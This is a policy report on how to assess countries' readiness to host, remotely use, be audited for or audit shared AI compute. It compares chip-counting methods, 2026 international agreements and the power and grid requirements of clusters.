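# Measuring National Readiness to Host or Audit Shared AI Compute under International Arrangements

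## The arrangements and the four roles a country can take

AI compute is the specialised hardware used to train and run artificial intelligence models, together with the data centres that house it. It is expensive and very unevenly spread. Li and Mueller (2026), in *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI*, put the American and Chinese share of global AI investment at about 65%. There are two kinds of international plan for AI compute. In one, countries pool compute or lend it to each other. In the other, which so far exists mainly on paper, countries state what compute they have and let outsiders check. People who assess "national readiness" try to judge whether a country could do its part in either kind of plan, using evidence such as chip counts, grid data, statutes and security records.

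### Chips, clusters and megawatts

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed mainly for AI work. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference chip, and analysts convert other models into "H100-equivalents" to add up different chips. A single chip is far too slow to train a large model, so developers connect thousands of them into a cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of compute that can be treated as a single system. Most clusters are in one place because distant chips take longer to communicate. The same hardware can train a model, which is the part of development that needs the most compute, and then run many copies of it for users.

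Developers measure the compute used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) gives about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, a ten-thousandfold increase. Belfield thinks another increase of that size is possible by 2030.

Buildings are commonly measured by the electrical power they can draw, in megawatts (MW). Power limits how many chips an operator can run and cool, and is usually easier to find out than the number of chips inside. Belfield's example of a large site is a 960 MW Amazon campus beside a nuclear power station. The hypothetical training run of 2030 would need 5,000 MW, about as much as a city of a million people.

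Megawatts are a fairly loose proxy indicator for computing capacity, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of one that is hard to observe. In Belfield's account, those 5,000 MW power "tens of millions" of H100-equivalents. That works out to 500 watts each, including cooling, if there are 10 million of them, or about 170 watts if there are 30 million. The same power connection can therefore support computing capacities that differ by a factor of three, depending on chip efficiency. The site may also be half empty or full of ordinary servers.

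Sastry and colleagues argue that hardware is the input to AI that governments can most easily control. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to deliver and an inspector can count. A large cluster also draws enough power to be conspicuous. Few companies make the chips. Belfield finds that each sensitive good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in AI chip production have only one to three. The most advanced AI chips are also rare, making up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

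All of this assumes, as Belfield openly states, that the best models will keep needing far more compute than the rest. The case for international control of large data centres would be much weaker if algorithms improved a great deal or if developers learned to train across many scattered sites.

### Sharing compute and monitoring it

A compute-sharing arrangement is an agreement under which several countries fund, host or use common AI compute. Li and Mueller describe a few forms. States in a region can pool capacity. A country can also obtain capacity from a trusted partner under contractual and technical controls, or set up a "digital embassy" by keeping its data, and increasingly its computing jobs, in another country's data centre under agreed legal protections. Estonia has such an agreement with Luxembourg. Sharing schemes already operate regionally, and the clearest case is the European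 Union's EuroHPC programme, which co-funds supercomputers and places them in participating states that apply to host them. Li and Mueller favour sharing but warn that it is not automatically cheaper or safer than building at home, and that it can tie a country to a supplier in new ways.

A compute-monitoring arrangement is an agreement under which countries declare their AI compute and let others check the declarations or how operators use the machines. A declaration is a formal statement by a government or an operator of what chips and facilities it has and where they are. Monitoring gives members grounds to believe what other members tell them, whereas sharing gives them access to resources they lack.

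The two arrangements partly overlap. Before a country shares infrastructure, Li and Mueller want it to settle whose law applies if laws conflict or a government invokes emergency powers, and to know which controls enforce the promised protections, such as limits on who can enter the building. They also want the host to keep proving that it deserves trust, through audits, incident procedures and a workable way for users to leave. Even a host in a modest sharing scheme may therefore have to admit inspectors of some kind, who would check how it treats its foreign users but would have no authority over the country's other chips.

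### What exists in December 2026

No compute-monitoring treaty is in force. Governments concluded three AI agreements in the second half of 2026 that are relevant to the prospects for one, but none has checking compute among its announced tasks.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the agreement on 26 September, after a three-day summit in Washington. President Trump immediately set narrow limits on the channel. Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* quotes him as saying of American AI work, "I'm not looking to open it up," because, he said, the United States leads by at least a year. VOA (2026) reported that the channel was still not operational in mid-November.

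Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but added little on AI. They agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump also spoke of "certain joint safety mechanisms", a phrase translated here from the Polish in TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. But he came out against global regulation of AI the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His opposition is probably the best available evidence on how soon Washington would join a monitoring treaty.

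China has sponsored its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July to found the organization, which will have its seat there, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Brazil and Serbia among the signatories, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. *Waico*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union signed. By 10 November, the organization had 38 founding members and was still preparing to become fully operational. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that day that China was the first member to approve the agreement.

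Its main functions, as listed by RCC, include common technical standards, interoperable systems and support for open-source software. One of its objectives is wider access to AI. Better access to computing power is part of a separate Chinese action plan, which the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) summarised in July. The organization could plausibly be used to share compute one day, but a monitoring role looks much further off.

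The third agreement is the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners (Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates) signed on 15 November 2026. It is part of Pax Silica, an initiative that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind semiconductors and AI. The term "super intelligence" replaces "AI" in American documents from this period because Trump ordered the change, as The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains. The signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and to protect the ports, energy systems and networks that AI supply chains depend on.

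They also resolved to set up working groups. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reprinted the State Department's announcement, lists five proposed groups, including one on "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs" and one on security and resilience. These groups could write common security standards for host countries, though nobody has announced that they will. Membership does not give a country unrestricted access to American chips. The day after Singapore signed, Washington announced a licence requirement for advanced AI chips going there, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

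### Monitoring bodies on paper

Most designs for a monitoring body borrow from nuclear control, and Belfield's is among the fullest. It has four institutions. The first is domestic regulation, under which a developer planning a training run above a threshold (10²⁶ FLOP in Belfield's account) would notify its government and in time submit a risk assessment, while the largest data centres would send usage reports to auditors. The second is an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which would align these national rules, monitor compliance and promote access to AI. The third is a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. To press countries to comply, its members would not export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to any country that had not been judged compliant with the agency's standards. The fourth is a US-led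 partnership of allied governments and companies that would jointly carry out the largest training runs at heavily secured sites. The first three depend on monitoring, while the partnership is a sharing arrangement.

The plan relies throughout on access to chips as the inducement, and this is also the part most open to criticism. Belfield expects critics to object, as they do to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it divides the world into states that are allowed a dangerous capability and states that are not. Large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which had no effective regime for frontier AI in 2024, could resent the conditions. Belfield also thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such an agency would be easier to found but much less informative, because it would exclude the country whose compute the others most want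 to know about.

None of this would happen quickly. The IAEA did not reach its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, which Belfield counts as thirteen years after the agency's founding. Belfield also treats on-site inspection of data centres as a long-term goal.

What a country has to prepare for also depends on what the agency oversees. Belfield's agency would monitor particular firms and facilities, whereas the International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 would certify whole jurisdictions. For certification, a country has to show that its regulator works, while for facility inspections it has to get outside inspectors into private data centres. Belfield sees a spectrum between the two, so a real agency might well require some of each. Sastry and colleagues add further options, including an international registry of AI chips and privacy-preserving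 ways of monitoring computing jobs, but they disagree among themselves about which of these, if any, would be desirable.

### Host, remote user, audited country, auditing country

Across these schemes, real and proposed, a country can take four roles. A host has shared compute on its territory. A remote user takes part in a sharing arrangement by using compute abroad. An audited country declares its AI compute and has outsiders check it. An auditing country supplies inspectors, laboratories or analysis for checking others. One country can hold several roles at once.

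| Role | What the country contributes | What the role demands |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Territory, power and legal protection for shared compute | Spare electricity and a grid connection that arrives in time; network links; permission to import advanced chips; laws that still protect foreign users in an emergency; secure sites |
| Remote user | Money, data or research projects | Reliable international connections; staff who can prepare and run large computing jobs; domestic law that lets the data leave; a fallback if the host cuts access |
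| Audited country | Declarations, and access for those who check them | An accurate register of chips and sites; legal power to make private operators report; a right of entry for inspectors; rules that protect trade and state secrets during a visit |
| Auditing country | Inspectors, laboratories, analysis | Specialists in chips, data centres and security; equipment for examining hardware; a record of keeping confidences; acceptance by the country under inspection |

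The demands of these roles overlap only partly. Electricity is the main requirement for a host but is nearly irrelevant to an auditor. A large stock of chips helps a host, but it makes the audited country's job harder because there is more to declare and there are more operators to compel. Belfield worries about "compute havens", countries that would attract data centres by staying outside the common rules, much as tax havens attract money. Such a country could rank very high on megawatts and still be almost impossible to audit.

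Britain is a milder case. Li and Mueller cite reports that a new grid connection there takes about eight to ten years, so a group of countries that wanted a site of several hundred megawatts running by 2029 would probably have to choose another country. The government has created "AI Growth Zones" to speed up planning approval, which may help, but planning approval does not guarantee a grid connection. Britain could still join the same group as a remote user without waiting for either.

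It would start ahead of most countries as an auditor because it has a government institute that tests AI models. Belfield describes an agreement between that institute and its American counterpart to share information, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test. This experience would only be a head start, because testing a model takes different skills from examining chips in a rack.

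A country with the same laboratories and engineers can be fit for a role under one agreement and unfit under another. British staff would be unremarkable in an inspectorate that the Pax Silica countries set up among themselves. Under a treaty between the United States and China, Beijing might well refuse them because Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration. VOA reported that China's foreign ministry, when asked about that declaration, objected to closed and exclusive groupings.

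So a country's readiness can only be judged for a specific role under a specific agreement, and the same applies to published scores. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) reports on the readiness of 24 countries across six dimensions and 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Most of the countries were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. These findings are relevant to which countries could audit or be audited, and they are not encouraging. But the report measures readiness to govern the risks of frontier AI, so a country could do well on all six dimensions and still have no spare electricity for a cluster. According to the report, the results should also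 not be read as a ranking.

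## Counting the AI compute already in a country

An assessment of whether a country could host shared compute, or open its own to an audit, usually starts with the number of AI chips it already has. Few governments can supply that number. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) observes in *The geography of AI compute* that countries treat AI compute as a strategic asset but don't systematically track it. The World Bank's *Compute* (2025) gives some reasons: cloud companies guard the details of their hardware, governments worry about national security, and there is no common reporting standard.

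Researchers therefore count or measure things that are easier to see, such as the chip types that a cloud company rents out, the power supply of commercial data centres, or the cooling fans on a roof. These methods can give very different estimates for the same country.

### Chip types in the public cloud

Public cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computers to anyone who pays. Customers must choose a cloud region, the area where the provider offers services, and not every chip is available in every region. Providers have to tell customers which chips they can rent in each region, so outsiders can use the same information to map availability.

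Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins drew the first one in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). They listed every region that six large providers (the three above plus China's Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) were running in October 2023, noted whether customers could rent any of five Nvidia chips in each, and added up the regions by country. No region offered two of the chips, which Nvidia had designed for China to get around American export rules. The other three were the V100 of 2017, the A100 of 2020 and the H100, the best available at the time.

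The census found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately. At least one of the chips was available in 101 of those regions, across 30 countries. China had 27 of the 101 and the United States had 22, together nearly half the total. But the American regions had much better hardware. Eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands.

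Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries into three groups on this basis. "Compute North" countries have chips suited to training models, and their table shows 17 with A100s or H100s. The 13 "Compute South" countries offered only V100s, which are more useful for running models than for developing them. All other countries are in the "Compute Desert", with no AI chips in the public cloud. In 2023 the desert included Spain, Finland and the United Arab Emirates, although they had ordinary cloud regions.

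The OECD then took up the method. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to produce regular statistics and uses the 2023 census as the pilot. The full version covers nine providers, which account for over 70% of world spending on public cloud. In the pilot, 13 OECD members had cloud chips suitable for training models, four more had chips suitable only for running them, and the rest had none.

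*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) reports a later census of nine providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives the totals as 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips, in 33 countries. Of those countries, 24 could support training. Some of the rise from 17 to 24 in under two years may come from the longer list of providers rather than from new training hosts.

The OECD has since automated the work. A program queries the interface that each provider's customers use to order machines. It retrieves the provider's regions, the availability zones within them, the machines offered in each zone and the chips in those machines. An availability zone is the smallest location a customer can choose and holds one or more data centres. The OECD then places each chip in one of four tiers.

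| Tier | What the chips can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train, fine-tune and run models | Nvidia A100, H100 and B300; Amazon Trainium; Google TPU v7 |
| 2 | Fine-tune and run models | Nvidia V100, A10 and L4 |
| 3 | Run models only | Nvidia T4; Amazon Inferentia |
| 4 | No useful AI work | Nvidia Tesla P100 and M60 |

Fine-tuning means adapting an existing model with a comparatively small amount of extra training. The OECD assigns each zone the tier of its best chip, so a zone with one Tier 1 chip type is Tier 1 regardless of its other chips. Zones with no chips in any tier form a fifth group. The OECD then counts each country's zones and calculates the share in each tier.

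The main weakness of this method is that it records whether a provider offers a chip type, not how many chips there are. A zone with a few dozen A100s and a zone with 50,000 B300s would both be Tier 1. Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked ten experts about quantities, including three from large cloud companies, but none would give a number. The interviewees said that quantities vary a lot between regions, and that some regions have so few chips that only a limited number of customers can use them at once. They also agreed that American regions probably have more of any given chip than foreign regions offering the same one. Counting chips would therefore probably widen the American lead, and it could easily reorder the countries in the middle of the table, where an assessor most needs the data.

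A higher Tier 1 share does not necessarily mean that a country has more chips. A country whose only zone offers A100s scores 100% in Tier 1, while a country with 40 zones, ten of them in Tier 1, scores 25% even though it very likely has far more chips.

There are smaller problems too. Tier 1 ranges from a chip launched in 2020 to the B300, and the OECD's published list puts Google's TPU v3 chip in both of the top two tiers. The automated version covers Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Exoscale. It omits Huawei, which was in the 2023 census, as well as Oracle and CoreWeave, two big suppliers of AI compute. The OECD plans to add all three. The old and new figures use different units and cover different providers, so they do not form a time series, and the OECD urges caution in comparing versions.

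Even a perfect cloud census would leave out private clusters and government supercomputers, which matters a lot for monitoring. One interviewee argued that any advanced chips smuggled into China would go to private clusters, because a public cloud company that openly offered them would risk its business with Nvidia.

### Megawatts, secure servers and supercomputers

The World Bank uses older and broader statistics, which cover many more countries. Its figures for colocation centres, buildings whose owners rent out space and power for other companies' servers, come from the research firm TeleGeography. In June 2025, high-income countries had 77% of the world's colocation capacity in megawatts, upper-middle-income countries had 18%, lower-middle-income countries 5% and low-income countries less than 0.1%.

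The Bank also counts secure internet servers, which serve encrypted web pages, and uses the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest known supercomputers. The table gives shares of the world total as rounded percentages.

| Measure | United States | Other high-income countries | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation capacity (megawatts) | 39 | 38 | 7 | 16 |
| Secure internet servers | 50 | 41 | 1 | 7 |
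| TOP500 supercomputers (number) | 35 | 51 | 9 | 5 |
| TOP500 supercomputers (capacity) | 48 | 48 | 2 | 1 |

Poorer countries other than China have 16% of colocation data centre capacity, measured in megawatts, but only 1% of supercomputers. Both figures are probably right, because the megawatts include ordinary servers. A commercial data centre in Brazil or Indonesia therefore shows mainly that someone there can power and cool a large building. Colocation figures also leave out the sites that cloud companies build for their own use, a serious gap now that those companies own most of the AI chips.

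The number of secure servers is the weakest of these measures for counting AI compute. A server doesn't need an AI chip to serve a web page, so the count mostly reflects how much online business a country does. The United States has 20,000 times as many secure servers per person as low-income countries, but that gap is weak evidence of where a model could be trained.

The TOP500 lists large computers, but it ranks them on a test that uses 64-bit arithmetic, the precision that physics simulations need, whereas developers now train most leading AI models with 8-bit numbers. Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite an OECD finding that most scientific supercomputers were not designed for AI training. Operators also decide whether to submit a machine. A 2023 OECD study found that China had 32% of the listed systems, the largest share of any country. By June 2025 the Bank found only 9%, and it warns that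 its figure for Chinese capacity is likely to be too low. Chinese operators have very probably stopped reporting machines that still exist.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) measures AI compute more directly by counting only AI supercomputers that governments own or back. China has the most, with 85, compared with 44 in Europe and Central Asia, 41 in North America and two in South Asia. Stanford HAI describes the count as a proxy for high-end public capacity, not a full measure of national compute. The machines counted also vary widely in size.

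China's share of the world's compute is 1% measured by secure servers, 2% by supercomputing capacity, 7% by colocation megawatts and 27% by cloud regions with AI chips. Averaging these figures would not produce a sensible estimate, because they measure different things and at least one depends on what China chooses to reveal.

### Tracing chips to owners and sites

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, comes closest to counting the chips themselves. It uses two separate methods, one based on financial data and the other on examining data center buildings.

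Estimates based on financial data start with the revenue that Nvidia and other chip designers report. Dividing that revenue by estimated prices gives the number of chips sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership explains how it then allocates those chips to buyers. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how that half divides between Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI checks the split against each company's capital spending. It converts chips to H100-equivalents based on how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second. *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that those five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

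The drawback for a national assessment, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* acknowledges, is that the data show who owns the chips but not where they are. Microsoft's chips might be in Virginia or Sweden, and a chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft counts as Microsoft's. The estimates for China also leave out smuggled chips, which may be numerous. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the missing $3 billion is smuggled AI hardware, as Epoch AI thinks the pattern suggests, an estimate of Malaysia's stock based on its imports would be far too high.

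The search for buildings provides the locations. Epoch AI finds candidate sites through news, company announcements, permits and satellite images, and then estimates their size from the cooling equipment. Its *Methodology* for data centres gives the steps:

- Count the cooling units, and the fans on each, in a high-resolution image.
- Estimate the heat that each unit can remove, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products.
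- Multiply by the number of units and divide by an overhead factor. This gives the power available to the computers, called IT power.
- Divide IT power by the power that one chip needs, including its share of the server and the network. This gives the number of chips.

For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, almost exactly the figure stated in a permit. Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The last step is less certain because the chips cannot be seen. Unless the operator has disclosed the chip model, Epoch AI infers it from the building's owner and opening date. For example, it assumes that a Google site starting up in early 2026 contains a mix of two recent Google chips.

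By December 2026 Epoch AI's *Data centers* covered 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts, most of them in the United States. The largest is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 MW and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Ranking sites by power can misstate which has more compute, as the next two show. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100-equivalents. The Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW but 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, over 50% more per megawatt.

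In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) used Epoch AI's data in July to calculate how much of the world's AI compute these methods account for. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, they could trace 15.7 million, or 78%, to an owning company. Only 15% were in facilities that Epoch AI had identified. (The 20.2 million are almost certainly H100-equivalents, not physical chips, since Epoch AI uses that unit for its totals.) Of the remaining 4.5 million, they attribute 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace much of this, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

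Epoch AI's coverage has since passed the 15% figure. It launched its site database in November 2025 with 13 American data centres. By September 2026 the database listed 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. On 3 December Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

That interval is very wide. Much of the rise must come from a bigger search, so a country can appear in the database, or its total there can grow, without the country having installed anything. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to get a more balanced picture, but it relies heavily on permits, which many countries do not publish. It mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, and it expects to miss many sites under 100 MW, which could add up to a significant amount of compute. A zero in this database is therefore decent evidence that a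 country has no giant AI campus in the open, but poor evidence for any stronger claim, such as that the country has little AI compute.

All of these figures age quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. At that rate, the computing power sold each quarter has quadrupled since the World Bank's June 2025 data, and the 2023 cloud census is even more outdated.

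### Territory, owner and chip vendor

Even a perfect count of the chips in a country would not show who controls them. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three levels of control: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that designed the chips.

A project in the United Arab Emirates shows how far these can diverge. The "Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud" appears in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It has more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. On the level of territory it is Emirati, and it serves the government of Abu Dhabi. The American company Oracle operates the cloud, with infrastructure from the Emirati group G42 underneath, and an American company designed the chips. (The OECD's count would miss it for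 now, because it does not yet cover Oracle.)

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) is a larger company-level study, though it records who operates each site, not who owns it. It covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, identified from news reports, government announcements and industry sources up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but 48% by investment value. Among projects with a stated AI purpose, the American share of value was 56%. Chinese companies accounted for 5% of the total value across all projects, and domestic operators for only 11%.

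These figures are rough. The sample depends on press reports, investment is a proxy for computing capacity, and Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which make up 36% of the value. Those projects could shift the shares considerably. Even so, I would be surprised if better data made the American role look small, since the identified projects alone put the American share at 48%.

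The dependence is even greater at the level of the chip vendor. CNAS tracks 185 "sovereign AI" projects, meaning projects that governments have funded for national strategic reasons. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. Over three-fifths of all 185 projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company.

Which level matters depends on the role. An agency that sends inspectors needs consent from the government of the country where the building is. If it wants usage logs, it also needs the cooperation of the operator, who may answer to another government. For a host that promises its partners uninterrupted service, the chip vendor's government can matter as much as its own, because the vendor's government decides whether replacement chips arrive. A country that ranks high on territory alone could therefore depend partly on the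 US government to keep its promises as a host.

### South Korea, Australia and Italy

The measures give different results for three American allies. *Compute North vs. Compute South* put all three in the group of countries equipped for training because they had public cloud regions with A100s. But *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), lists the same three as having no major publicly known AI chip concentrations in operation.

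| Country | Cloud regions, October 2023 | With AI chips | With A100s | With H100s | Major known AI site in operation, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Australia | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Italy | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |

The findings conflict mostly because they concern different scales. A country needs only one region where a customer can rent an A100 to count as Compute North, while the Carnegie paper is about concentrations of chips big enough to attract public notice. The two findings can both be true of a country that has a few thousand chips spread over several commercial data centres. The dates do not explain the conflict, because the Carnegie finding is more than two and a half years newer and the stock of chips in all three countries should have grown in that time.

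South Korea has at least one cluster that would appear in neither source. According to CNAS, a consortium led by SK Telecom trained a language model called A.X K1 on Nvidia H200 chips that SK Telecom had bought itself. The cluster grew from 1,024 to 1,536 chips during the project, and the main training run took about 73 days. The census does not count these chips because SK Telecom is not among the cloud providers it covers. The cluster would also be too small for a list of major sites. It would draw about 1.5 MW at roughly a kilowatt per chip, the ratio that Koopmanschap and Barten use for the similar H100, and Colossus 2 has nearly a thousand times its computing power.

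Training the model was still a substantial effort. It uses 33 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each word fragment it processes, and it was trained on about 10 trillion fragments. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per fragment, which gives about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4.

An assessor could reasonably conclude that South Korea has people who can run a cluster of more than a thousand chips for months, and that it could probably host a regional research machine of that size. These counts don't show that anyone there has run a 100 MW AI site. The country may well get one soon, since Richardson and colleagues list it among the places with large existing or planned data-centre projects that have no identifiable American or Chinese operator.

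The evidence for the other two, Australia and Italy, is thinner. Australia had as many cloud regions as Japan or India in 2023, but only three of its nine offered AI chips. It has plans for gigawatt-scale sites, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect these, at best, to match what industry leaders built years earlier. Italy qualified for Compute North because of a single region. The World Bank nonetheless lists it among the European countries with "substantial computing power", based on supercomputers, servers and colocation centres. These would be useful in a research partnership, but much less so to partners who wanted to train a frontier model in Italy.

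### From existing stock to room for more

A large stock of AI compute shows that a country could once offer land, power, network links and access to imported chips on terms that at least one company accepted. The country probably has trained operators too, but it may have no capacity left for more compute. In 2023 the Netherlands had the only cloud region outside the United States with H100s, and Singapore had AI chips in five of its six regions. According to the World Bank, the Netherlands, Singapore and Ireland have all at some point suspended construction of new data centres to protect their power grids.

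Germany has 41 of the TOP500 supercomputers, 10% of the world's secure servers and 5.5% of its colocation centres. Yet it comes last in the Carnegie paper's ranking of countries by how profitable a new AI data centre would be, because projects there take the longest. The United States and the United Arab Emirates come top, with Finland and Canada close behind. In October 2023, the Emirates and Finland had no public cloud regions with AI chips.

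The ranking comes from a financial model and changes easily. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, and an 18-month war-related delay would drop the Emirates to fourth. The ranking also measures returns to investors, which may matter little to governments willing to subsidise a shared site. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a country's current stock of compute predicts its future capacity.

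The amount of compute already in a country is an even poorer guide to its readiness as a remote user, since a country in the Compute Desert can still fill that role. When a country is audited, outsiders can use the counts as a rough check on its declaration, and a large discrepancy in either direction would be a reason to ask questions.

An assessor choosing a host would learn more from a country's most recent large site than from its total compute. Epoch AI's satellite images show when builders cleared the land, put on the roofs and finished construction. The largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. The same dates for a candidate host would show how quickly it can add capacity now, if it has built a site large enough to see in the images.

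## Checking power, networks and skills

A country that built its last large site quickly may still be unable to support the next one. An assessor therefore has to work out what power, network links and staff the proposed cluster would need, then compare those needs with what the site and its users have.

### From chips to megawatts

The calculation starts with a chip's rated power, the most it draws at full load. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* gives 700 watts for Nvidia's H100 and 1,200 for the newer GB200. So 10,000 GB200 chips need 12 MW before anything else on the site is switched on. Epoch AI estimates the rest with three multipliers:

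- Servers also contain ordinary processors, storage and the links between chips. Multiplying by 1.53 gives 18.4 MW.
- Switches between servers, and the machines that manage the cluster, add a factor of 1.14. That makes 20.9 MW.
- Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add a factor of 1.4, for a total of about 29 MW.

Operators usually publish the last ratio, known as power usage effectiveness, as a yearly average. Epoch AI uses the value at full load, which is the right one for sizing a grid connection because the connection has to cover the hour of highest demand. The ratio also varies by site. Air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ in efficiency by a factor of two, so an assessor looking at a hot, dry location should ask about water as well as electricity.

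The chip model matters even more. The table repeats the calculation for four Nvidia generations. The B300 and Rubin ratings come from MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026). For the H100, the table replaces the first two multipliers with a single factor of 1.82, which Epoch AI uses for that chip's servers.

| Chip | Rated power (watts) | 10,000 chips alone (MW) | Whole site (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
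| H100 | 700 | 7 | 18 |
| GB200 | 1,200 | 12 | 29 |
| B300 | 1,400 | 14 | 34 |
| Rubin | 2,300 | 23 | 56 |

The Rubin figure is probably too high. MUFG expects sites built for that chip to use liquid cooling and over 90% of their power for computing, which would bring the total down to about 45 MW. Even so, a proposal for "10,000 chips" could require 18 MW or more than twice that, and a government that agreed to host the cluster before the chip was chosen would not know how much power it had agreed to supply.

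A suitable building needs enough power and cooling at each rack, as well as enough megawatts in total. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that AI chips sit unusually close together, with 72 GB200s in one rack. Such a rack draws about 130 kilowatts, and 10,000 chips fill only 139 racks. A commercial data centre with 29 MW to spare may lack the cabling and cooling needed to use that much power in so few racks.

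### Spare capacity, outages and connection dates

A 29 MW cluster would be a small load for most countries. Epoch AI puts peak electricity demand at 19,000 MW in the Netherlands and 7,000 MW in New Zealand, so the cluster would add about 0.15% and 0.4% respectively. But it would use about 7% of Rwanda's generating capacity, which allAfrica puts at about 406 MW.

Spare capacity is a better comparison than total capacity. It is what the power stations can reliably supply in the busiest hour, minus demand in that hour and a reserve in case a large plant fails. A country with plenty of total capacity can still have nothing to spare on an evening when its reservoirs are low.

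A country can also have spare generation that does not reach the site. A 29 MW load would add little to national demand in the Netherlands, yet both the Netherlands and Germany have limited new data-centre connections, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024*. Large energy models don't help much in finding these local limits. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, rates the International Energy Agency's model as the best for global context but less useful for finding local grid stress, so an assessor needs the grid company's figures for the substation that would supply the site.

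National averages for access to electricity mislead for a similar reason, because they describe households. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2026) cites survey data showing that fewer than half of Africans get electricity from a reliable grid connection, which seems to rule out most of the continent as a host. But it also describes a planned 100 MW data centre that would run off-grid inside Uganda's Karuma hydropower station, which can generate 600 MW. The developers scheduled the first phase for the second half of 2026. It would use 25 MW, close to the GB200 example. If the project works as planned, its power supply will not depend on how many Ugandan homes have reliable electricity.

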